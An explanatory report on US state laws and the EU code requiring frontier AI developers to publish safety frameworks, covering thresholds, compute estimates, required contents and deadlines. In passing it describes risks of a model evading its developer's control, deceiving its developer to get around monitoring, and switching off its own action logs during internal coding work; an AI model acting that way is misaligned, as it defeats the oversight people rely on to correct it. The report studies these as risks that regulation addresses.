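# Publishing frontier AI safety frameworks by law: required contents, updates, redactions and enforceability

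## What a safety framework is and how publishing one became a legal duty

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a developer of highly capable AI models states how it will look for severe risks from those models and what it will do if it finds them. These risks could kill many people or cause billions of dollars in damage, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Companies began publishing these frameworks voluntarily in 2023. Since then, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring the largest developers to publish one, and the European Union has endorsed a code of practice whose signatories adopt one.

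"Frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose models of the day, which the laws identify mainly by the amount of computation used to train them. Companies have called their safety frameworks a Responsible Scaling Policy or a Preparedness Framework, while the EU code uses the term Safety and Security Framework and the state laws use frontier AI framework. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, defines such a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

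### From capability threshold to deployment decision

The core of a safety framework is the developer's promise to have certain protections in place before releasing any model that turns out to have a certain dangerous capability. Anthropic (2023) set out this promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, effective 19 September 2023. The company has since replaced that version, but its parts are easy to see, so it is still a good example to learn from.

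It starts with a capability threshold, which Anthropic called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) in imitation of the biosafety levels used for laboratories. A model reached ASL-3 if access to it would substantially raise the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with what a person could already do with search engines and textbooks. A model stayed at ASL-2 if it offered weapons information that no search engine would turn up, but too unreliably to be useful. Anthropic would check models during training for warning signs of ASL-3 abilities. A model over the threshold needed safeguards, including automated detection of misuse and security good enough that non-state attackers were unlikely to steal its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic committed not to release an ASL-3 model until thorough red-teaming, in which experts try to get harmful behaviour out of a model, had found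 no risk of catastrophe. It also committed to pause training before a model's abilities outstripped the security around it.

Some parts of this chain are much more precise than others. Anthropic's second route to ASL-3, for models that might copy themselves and survive without human help, set a threshold of 50% aggregate success on a listed set of tasks. An outsider with the tasks and the model could check that result, but nobody can check "substantially" in the same way. Anthropic conceded that evaluations for weapons risks were fundamentally difficult and that people still disagreed about how an attack would unfold. It had not yet defined ASL-4, and promised to do so before it first trained an ASL-3 model. A company therefore expects to rewrite its framework, probably more than once, and readers who want to know what it has promised need to know which version applies.

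### The framework and the transparency report

A framework describes the procedure a developer applies to all its frontier models, while a transparency report describes what happened when the developer applied that procedure to one model. People confuse the two fairly often, partly because companies had long published documents similar to transparency reports as "model cards" or "system cards".

SB 53 sets separate requirements for safety frameworks and transparency reports. A large frontier developer (one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates) must publish a framework. Each time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow the framework. Smaller frontier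 developers must publish only a basic report, with details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A developer may put the information required in its report in a model card instead of a separate document.

Neither document is much use alone. A test result means little unless the reader knows what result would have stopped the release, which the developer should have stated beforehand in its framework. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), complained that model cards vary widely in detail between developers, which can give the false impression that some models are safer than others. The committee also noted that transparency reports cover only released models, whereas the most serious risks may appear well before release. The framework, by contrast, must also describe how the developer manages risks from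 using its models internally. Summaries of its assessments of those risks go confidentially to California's Office of Emergency Services.

### Voluntary policies and the Seoul commitments

Anthropic says it was the first major AI company to publish such a policy, and it credits the idea to the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation. In 2023 the company described the policy's aims as clear expectations and accountability, so the idea that a published policy should bind the company that wrote it is older than any of the laws.

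Governments took up the practice at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government announced in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul* that developers without a safety framework would publish one before the next summit, in France. According to the law firm Freshfields, each framework would state the thresholds at which the company would regard a risk as intolerable, and the company would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below them. Taken literally, this goes further than the later state laws, which let the developer decide the thresholds and the response. But the commitment was voluntary, and the companies themselves would decide whether they had met it.

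Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty; the UK government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records additions up to February 2025. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, which evaluates AI models, counted twelve published policies in March 2025, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. METR's index of these documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, at one point listed six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

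That is a decent record for a voluntary scheme, and most of the best-known developers have published a framework. But this count doesn't measure the quality of the frameworks.

### The vetoed bill and the expert report

California's first attempt at a law, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, would have done far more than require publication. It covered models that cost over $100 million to train. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training began, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire outside auditors. It would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the training computation for a first offence and 30% after that. The public would also have seen the resulting records in redacted form.

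Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, mainly because of its scope. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where people would use a system and applied strict standards even to basic functions. Yet he wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted a law better grounded in evidence.

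He asked a group led by the academics Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes to supply the evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published on 17 June 2025, took no position on any particular bill but argued at length for public disclosure under the motto "trust but verify". Much of its case is historical. Tobacco companies confirmed the harms of smoking in their own research and campaigned to cast doubt on them. Energy companies modelled global warming with some accuracy while telling the public that the science was uncertain. The report states that it does not attribute the same motives to AI companies. I think its argument holds without them, because developers know more than anyone else about what their models can do, and outsiders cannot respond to risks they have not heard of.

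Companies had already published frameworks, but Bommasani and colleagues wrote that only time would show whether actual accountability would match the public declarations.

### SB 53 and the reason the Legislature gave

Wiener's 2025 bill began as little more than a whistleblower measure. After the expert report came out, he rewrote it around disclosure. *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (MultiState, 2025) quotes him summarizing the difference from the previous year's bill as "No liability." Amendments in the Assembly then removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he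 vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

The law still selects models by training computation, the criterion Newsom had objected to. In its findings, the Legislature partly conceded his point, accepting that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and may then need further legislation. One plausible reason the objection mattered less is that imposing a duty to publish on the wrong models does less harm than imposing a duty to shut them down.

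The California Legislature found that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" to ensure transparency and protect the public. It therefore concluded that reporting had to become "mandatory, standardized, and objective".

METR's list of missing frameworks partly supports the first half of that finding, but some of the companies on it may fall below the law's thresholds, in which case SB 53 does not require them to publish one. The second half fits the statute less well. SB 53 lists topics that a framework must address, but according to the committee's analysis, it sets no particular standards for the disclosures. Two developers can therefore both comply while making very different commitments.

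### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's legislature had meanwhile passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. The original text was closer to SB 1047 and banned deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. *California's SB 53*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, put the penalties at up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The Forum saw the bill's alignment with California as the central question while it awaited Governor Kathy Hochul's decision in the autumn of 2025. New York amended the act in March 2026, and the version that takes effect on 1 January 2027 uses California's term, frontier AI framework. Illinois followed with its own act in July 2026.

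The European route is less direct. The EU AI Act, a binding regulation, places duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, its term for large-scale harms from the most advanced models. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), drafted by independent experts and published by the European Commission on 10 July 2025, sets out one way to meet those duties. Only its Safety and Security chapter deals with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that declines must still meet the Act's duties and show compliance by other means. The Commission's list of signatories includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

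### What publication is for

One aim of publication is to inform outsiders. Bommasani and colleagues favoured disclosure to the public as well as to regulators, because citizens, journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to notice harm from a technology, especially where governments are short of staff. They also thought disclosure would help governments, because officials who know what developers do can write better rules and focus limited enforcement resources where they matter.

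The other aim is to create a text that a developer can be held to. SB 53 now requires a large frontier developer to comply with its framework as well as publish it, and prohibits it from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. The Attorney General can seek civil penalties for violations, so a court can judge a company's conduct against what used to be only a description of its plans.

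The company itself writes the commitments that the law enforces. A precise commitment tells outsiders more but exposes the developer to greater legal risk, so enforcement gives a cautious developer a reason to be vague. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 assessment of twelve companies' documents, found that commitments were already so loose that readers would struggle to predict a company's decisions or to tell whether it had kept its word. A company that combined the best practices of all its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median. The assessment covers documents written before SB 53 took effect and required companies to comply with them, so it cannot show whether the legal duty leads companies to write more or only to write more carefully.

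## Working out who must publish, and from when

Whether a company must publish a safety framework depends mainly on how much computation it used to train its largest model and, in the American states, on its revenue in the previous calendar year. This test is fairly easy to apply because nobody has to decide first whether the model is dangerous. But the computation is harder to add up than it looks, because developers now keep training a model long after its first run.

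### The California test

SB 53 covers only foundation models, which the California Legislature defines as models that are trained on broad data, produce general-purpose outputs and can be adapted to many tasks. A very large model that only forecasts the weather would probably fall outside the law. A foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), where an operation is a single step of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Compute thresholds often refer to floating-point operations, or FLOP, which work on decimal numbers. California also counts integer (whole-number) operations, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by switching to them.

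The total includes the original training run and any training the developer adds later, such as fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) or reinforcement learning (in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts).

A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run in which it intends to use that much computing power. Planning the run is not enough, but the company does not have to finish it. Covering developers this early makes sense in a law that also deals with internal use and the security of unreleased weights. But coverage can then depend on what a company intended, which outsiders have no good way of checking. A developer that trains in stages might argue that it had not yet decided to exceed the threshold.

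Only a large frontier developer must publish a framework. The $500 million revenue test covers the gross revenue of the company and its affiliates in the preceding calendar year, from every source, not just from AI or from California. An affiliate is any person that controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares a controlling owner with it. A small laboratory inside a large corporation is therefore covered, but the revenue of minority investors does not count toward an independent laboratory's total.

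Because investment does not count as revenue, a start-up could raise several billion dollars, train one of the most capable models in the world, sell very little, and owe only the basic transparency report. The Legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier", but this start-up would be at the frontier.

The revenue test also applies year by year. A frontier developer with revenue of $480 million in 2025 and $700 million in 2026 would become a large frontier developer on 1 January 2027. SB 53 has no grace period for writing a framework, so the developer would have to prepare one in advance.

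By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. It has to consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Any change to the thresholds would still need new legislation.

### The same numbers in New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, repeats California's compute and revenue tests almost word for word. According to *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, a comparison of the two acts by the law firm Cooley, the original RAISE text instead applied to developers that had spent more than $5 million on computation for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. That spending test would have covered a well-funded start-up with few sales.

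The original text also covered models made by knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a model, usually a smaller one, to imitate a frontier model's outputs. New York dropped that provision, so a distilled model now counts only if its own training uses more than 10²⁶ operations, even though it may have much of the larger model's ability.

New York's act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. SB 53 has no such clause, although the law firm Cooley points out that California courts generally presume that the state's laws do not apply outside it. The difference hardly matters for a company that sells a chatbot across the country. Crowell & Moring's alert *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states.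 The wording could matter for a developer that trains a model elsewhere and uses it only internally.

Only New York has an academic exemption. It covers accredited colleges and universities in the state, to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models, and Empire AI, a public-private research consortium. Few universities could afford a training run of this size, but several have revenue well above $500 million, so a private university that did one might have to publish a framework under California or Illinois law.

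The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* keeps the two thresholds but leaves out the words "intends to use". It covers anyone who trains, or initiates the training of, a frontier model with the necessary computing power. Since the act defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, a company halfway through its first such run could argue that it does not have a frontier model yet. That argument is much harder to make in California and New York, where the laws include the words "intends to use".

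The Illinois act's territorial wording appears in the section on registration, which bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The section on frameworks does not repeat that wording. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) nevertheless treats activity in Illinois as a condition for the whole act, and most companies will probably read it the same way.

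New York requires a similar filing, and both states must publish a list of the companies that have filed. The lists will show which developers consider themselves covered. California has no register, so if a company's website has no framework, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company is breaking the law or falls below a threshold.

### The European threshold and the signatories

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. The provider can try to persuade the European Commission that its model does not pose such a risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing one. The Act has no revenue test, so it covers a small company with one large model on the EU market, wherever the company has its headquarters.

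A provider that crosses this threshold must assess and reduce systemic risks. The duty to adopt a Safety and Security Framework comes from the EU Code, so a provider has it only if it has signed the Code. Even a signatory has to publish only a summary, and only in certain circumstances.

Euronews (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. The European Commission listed 28 companies that had signed the whole code in April 2026 and 21 in September 2026, including Amazon and IBM. None of the eight companies that disappeared from the list is a well-known developer of frontier models. The number of signatories is a poor guide to how many frameworks exist, because the Safety and Security chapter matters only to the few signatories whose models pose systemic risk.

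xAI, which signed only that chapter, must show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. As far as the framework is concerned, it has made the same commitment as a full signatory.

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said Meta refused to sign because the Code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. TechInformed noted that the first list of signatories included no Chinese companies, and neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek appears on the September 2026 list.

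A provider that does not sign the Code loses the legal certainty that signatories get, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. As a non-signatory, Meta has no European duty to write the Code's Safety and Security Framework. It would owe a frontier AI framework in California, however, once it had begun training a model intended to pass 10²⁶ operations, because its revenue is far above the state's threshold.

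### Adding up the operations

A common rule of thumb gives a first estimate of training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter for each token.

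Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵, floating-point operations. That is more than three times the EU threshold and about a third of the American one. The table compares this model with two larger ones.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Above the EU threshold (10²⁵)? | Above the state threshold (10²⁶)? |
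|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| 1 trillion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

The rule assumes that the model uses every parameter for every token. Many large models have a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only some of the parameters for each token, so the calculation should count these active parameters rather than the advertised total. A trillion-parameter model that uses 50 billion parameters per token would need only about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 20 trillion tokens, which is below both thresholds.

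The model in the middle row is 10²⁵ operations short of the state threshold, and reinforcement learning could make up the difference. Generating each token of an attempt takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six more, so a trillion-parameter model uses roughly 8 × 10¹² operations per token. It would therefore reach the threshold after about 1.25 trillion tokens of attempts, a twelfth of the tokens in the original run, and its developer would become a frontier developer without training a new base model. SB 53 counts "computing for" reinforcement learning but does not specify whether that includes generating the attempts. If only the learning step counted, reaching the threshold would take about 1.7 trillion tokens.

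Suppose a start-up downloads someone else's model, which took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and fine-tunes it slightly. The result is arguably still a frontier model, because the compute total includes the original training run. But California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, the necessary computing power, and the start-up has used almost none. On the most natural reading, it is not covered. Cooley still advises companies that fine-tune, retrain or otherwise materially modify frontier models to check whether they are covered.

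Crowell & Moring wrote in 2026 that only a handful of models exceeded 10²⁶ operations, and that analysts projected about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. These figures are rough, because the firm did not name the analysts and developers often don't disclose their training compute. More models must exceed the EU's threshold, since it is lower than the American one. If the projection is roughly right, a threshold that now covers a few models will soon cover many that are no longer among the most capable, which is one reason for California's yearly review. The number of companies with a framework duty should grow more slowly, because one framework covers all of a developer's frontier models and the revenue test still applies.

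### The timetable

Governor Hochul signed the original RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. The European dates come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | EU duties for newly released general-purpose models |
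| 1 January 2026 | SB 53, including the duty to publish a framework |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission enforcement of the EU duties |
| 1 January 2027 | The RAISE Act, including its framework duty; registration in Illinois |
| 2 August 2027 | EU deadline for models released before 2 August 2025 |
| 1 January 2028 | Framework and audit duties in Illinois |

January 2026 was the most important date for most large American developers, because a company above both thresholds had to have a framework on its website by then. It can use much the same document in New York and Illinois. The later dates add duties, such as the Illinois audit, and more attorneys general who can seek penalties. The White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws, but Cooley noted that the California and New York acts stand until Congress or the courts intervene.

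In Europe, a signatory must also finalise each framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model has met the systemic-risk threshold, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The duties already applied between August 2025 and August 2026, but the Commission could not yet demand information or order a recall. Providers of older models have longer to comply, and a provider that withdraws such a model before August 2027 may never have to make it comply.

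## Writing the framework under the US state laws

A company above both state thresholds must publish a framework that covers ten items, from the standards it follows to the risks of using its own models internally. The company decides most of what it writes under each item, but the legal definition of catastrophic risk determines which harms the framework addresses. All three states use the same definition and the same ten items, although New York requires more detail on the items.

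### The harms a framework must address

In California, a catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the way the developer builds, stores, uses or deploys a frontier model must contribute materially to the harm. Because the definition includes storage, a company may have contributed to the harm by how it stored an unreleased model's weights if thieves copy them and use them in an attack.

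The harm must also come from a single incident, which excludes damage that builds up gradually. If a thousand swindlers each use the same model to steal $2 million, the thefts total $2 billion, but none comes near the threshold. The act does not define "incident", so a prosecutor could try to treat a coordinated campaign as one. It also does not give a probability at which a risk becomes "foreseeable and material", so a developer and its critics can disagree about whether a risk counts.

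In addition, the incident must involve a model doing at least one of three things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

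The condition about human oversight leaves a large gap for hacking. Suppose a criminal group uses a model to find flaws in hospital software and write the attack code, checks every step itself, and causes $3 billion in damage. The harm is large enough to qualify, but people supervised the model throughout and the attack involved none of the listed weapons. A lawyer might argue that a user who tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards has made it evade its developer's control, but that argument seems weak. If the group had given the model a target and left it to work alone, the second route would probably apply. A framework can therefore comply without a threshold for helping human hackers, even though this is one of the more obvious ways to misuse a capable model.

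The definition also has exclusions, so a developer need not address risks from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This covers information that a model repeats from a textbook, but a developer cannot rely on the fact that a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer. The exclusion is harder to apply when a model assembles scattered published facts into a workable plan, because the plan itself may not exist elsewhere in a similar form.

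The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The second exclusion adds little, because the definition already requires material contribution. The New York and Illinois acts do not count a fall in share value as property damage, which could otherwise turn a minor incident into a billion-dollar one.

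New York's original RAISE text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), instead concerned "critical harm", which began at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It covered a much longer list of crimes that a model might commit unaided, but did not cover loss of control separately. If another person inflicted the harm, the developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in it, and that person's conduct had to be a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that these limits are gone and that both states now use a broad standard. The amended act is weaker in other ways, but it covers smaller disasters and ones in which the developer's part was less direct.

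### The ten items

The first item on California's list, in section 22757.12(a) of its Business and Professions Code, requires the developer to describe how it approaches incorporating national standards, international standards and industry-agreed best practices. The act does not name any. A company could, for example, choose the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and explain in a paragraph or two how its own procedures relate to it.

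Much of the rest of the framework depends on its thresholds. The developer must describe how it defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. It chooses the capabilities, the levels and the tests, and it may use several tiers, as Anthropic did with its ASL levels, or only one. The act does not expressly require a threshold for each route to harm, so a company might set thresholds for weapons and autonomous crime but not for loss of control. I doubt that would be legally safe, because a framework is by definition a set of protocols for catastrophic risks, and loss of control is one of them.

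The developer must describe how it applies mitigations based on those assessments. A list of safeguards applied to every model regardless of the results would not quite meet this requirement, because the framework has to connect the safeguards to the tests. But the act does not set a level to which the safeguards must reduce the risk. After the same alarming result, one company might filter the model's answers and another might cancel the release, and both could describe their response as applying mitigations.

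The developer must then describe how it reviews the assessments and the adequacy of the mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively internally. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Releasing a model to ten business customers is therefore deployment, but lending it to outside testers is not. The Illinois General Assembly added research to the exempt purposes, which should make it easier to share a model with a university. None of the acts defines "extensively", so a company might draw the line at giving a model to all its engineers, or at letting it run unattended for days. The company also decides who conducts the review and what result, if any, would stop a launch.

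The item on third parties concerns outsiders who assess the risks and check whether the mitigations work. It is unclear whether a company that uses none can comply by saying so. The phrase "approaches … using third parties" seems to allow that answer, as does the transparency report, where the company must state the extent to which outside evaluators took part, which could be zero. The Illinois audit does not ensure that outsiders assess the risks either. The act requires an audit of the company's compliance, not the safety audit of frontier models that Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes, and an auditor can check compliance without testing how dangerous a model is.

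The item on updating requires the developer to describe how it revisits its framework, including any criteria that trigger an update. The word "any" suggests that a company may have no criteria beyond the yearly review that the acts require. The developer must also explain how it determines that it has modified a model substantially enough to owe a new transparency report. This gives it the unusual power to decide, at least initially, when one of its legal duties begins. One company might publish a report for every new version number. Another might publish one only when scores on dangerous-capability tests rise by a fixed amount, so it could release small upgrades for months without publishing a new one.

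The cybersecurity item covers only unreleased model weights. It leaves out training code and research findings, which could help a thief build a similar model. The developer must describe how it protects the weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company, which includes secret changes by an employee as well as theft by a hacker. The item does not require any particular level of security, whereas Anthropic's first policy promised to make theft by non-state attackers unlikely. "Unreleased" most likely refers to weights that the company has not made available for download, even if customers already use the model through a website. A narrower reading, covering only models that the company has not launched, would exclude the most widely used ones.

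The developer must also describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, which the acts define quite narrowly. They cover actual harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control or unauthorised access to weights if it leads to death or bodily injury. The only incident that can qualify before any harm occurs is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The theft of a model's weights is therefore not a critical safety incident if nobody has yet been hurt as a result. Under the New York State Senate's original text, the theft could have qualified if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

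The incident procedure must be fast enough to meet the states' reporting deadlines. In California, a developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. In New York and Illinois, it has 72 hours from learning enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states allow only 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority. A company that needs a week to decide whether an event qualifies could meet California's 15-day deadline but not the 72-hour deadline in the other two states.

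The developer must describe the internal governance practices that ensure it carries out the rest of the framework. It could set up a safety committee or have its chief executive approve each launch. It doesn't have to name anyone, though the original RAISE text required the company to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. The Illinois auditor must still assess the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel", so from 2028 a company with nobody in charge will have to explain that to its auditor there.

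The final item is the developer's own use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. For example, a model that writes and tests code for the developer's engineers might find a way to switch off the logs that record its actions. The framework must describe how the developer assesses and manages such risks, even for a model it never intends to sell. This is the only item that names a specific way a model might misbehave, but the developer still decides how to look for it. The developer must also send the state a summary of its internal-use assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A California developer can set that other schedule itself, but in New York and Illinois the state agency has to agree to it.

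### The difference between "approaches" and "handles"

California requires a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" the ten items, and Illinois uses the same words. New York's act requires one that "describes in detail how the large frontier developer handles" them. A company can describe its approach mostly by setting out principles and intentions, but to describe how it handles a problem, it has to write about what it does. "In detail" should also rule out a one- or two-sentence answer, although the act does not specify how much detail is enough.

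An office in New York's Department of Financial Services will implement the state's act and may adopt rules for it, so it could later specify what an adequate description contains. It may also consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks directly.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three acts "substantially harmonized" and argues that together they amount to a national standard in practice. The acts do cover substantially the same topics, but their wording differs, and a developer that publishes one framework for all three states will need to meet the most demanding wording, which is New York's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* advises companies to examine whether their existing governance practices and documents can be used to comply with the New York act. A developer that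 wrote its framework for SB 53 should check in particular that the framework describes practices as well as principles.

None of the three acts sets a minimum standard for what the company describes. A framework can set a high threshold and describe weak safeguards, as long as it covers both. The original RAISE text did set a minimum standard. Its "safety and security protocol" had five parts, the first describing reasonable protections that would appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm if successfully carried out. The cybersecurity protections also had to be reasonable, including against sophisticated attackers.

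The protocol also had to describe the testing procedure in detail. The tests had to examine whether the model could evade control, and whether someone could misuse it, modify it, run it with more computing power, combine it with other software or use it to create another frontier model. The fourth of the protocol's five parts had to enable the developer or a third party to comply with the act, and the fifth had to designate the senior personnel responsible for compliance. Separately, the company had to keep records that would allow a third party to repeat its tests.

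The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) described the requirements of California's SB 53 (the TFAIA) as "more prescriptive" than those of the original RAISE text. SB 53 does cover more topics, but the original RAISE text would have let a New York court find a protocol inadequate because its protections were unreasonable. SB 53 gives courts no comparable ground for rejecting a framework, so a company can publish a poor plan and still comply. A decent argument for omitting such a standard is that judges would have had to decide what counts as reasonable protection for a technology on which experts still disagree.

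New York considered an even more useful requirement. The first version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), introduced in March 2025, required a protocol to state its compliance requirements with "sufficient detail and specificity" for the developer or a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. The New York State Senate's first revision kept the clause, but the version that the legislature passed in June omitted it, along with a yearly independent audit. That version also required the developer to "describe" its protections instead of "specify" them.

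The March 2026 amendment, which Governor Hochul negotiated with lawmakers, later removed the standard of reasonable protections, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment also replaced the five-part protocol with California's ten items.

| Text | What the company must write | Standard for its protections | Must outsiders be able to check compliance from the document? |
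|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE bill as introduced, March 2025 | Specify protections; describe testing in detail | Reasonable; appropriately reduce risk | Yes |
| Original RAISE text, June 2025 | Describe protections; describe testing in detail | Reasonable; appropriately reduce risk | No |
| SB 53, September 2025 | Describe how it approaches ten items | None | No |
| RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 | Describe in detail how it handles the same items | None | No |
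| Illinois act, July 2026 | Describe how it approaches the same items | None | No |

Illinois brought back the yearly audit that New York had abandoned, in similar language, but not the clause on specificity. An Illinois auditor has to report whether the developer has substantially complied with its obligations, including the obligation to follow its own framework. Without the specificity clause, a framework could contain only general intentions, and the auditor may then have little to compare the company's conduct with. Illinois also requires the risk summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable, which will help researchers compare reports but won't make the frameworks more precise.

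### Two answers to the thresholds item

The difference that wording makes is easier to see with an example. Here is how an imaginary developer might answer the thresholds item in general terms:

> We define capability thresholds for catastrophic risk based on current science and expert judgement. We assess our frontier models against them at appropriate points in development, using a range of suitable methods, and may use more than one tier of thresholds where useful.

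A second imaginary developer might write this about biological weapons:

> Before deployment, and whenever training compute has grown fourfold since the last test, we run a trial with 100 biology graduates who have no weapons training. Half use the model with its safeguards switched off, and half use only the internet. Each person writes a plan for producing a biological agent, and outside experts mark the plan against a list of 40 steps. The model crosses our threshold if the group using it gets, on average, at least 10 more steps right than the internet-only group.

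Suppose the internet group gets 14 steps right on average and the group with the model gets 26. The difference is 12, so the second developer's model has crossed the threshold and the company has to apply the safeguards its framework requires at that point. If the first developer got the same numbers, nobody outside the company could tell whether its model had crossed a threshold, and its own staff might disagree about it.

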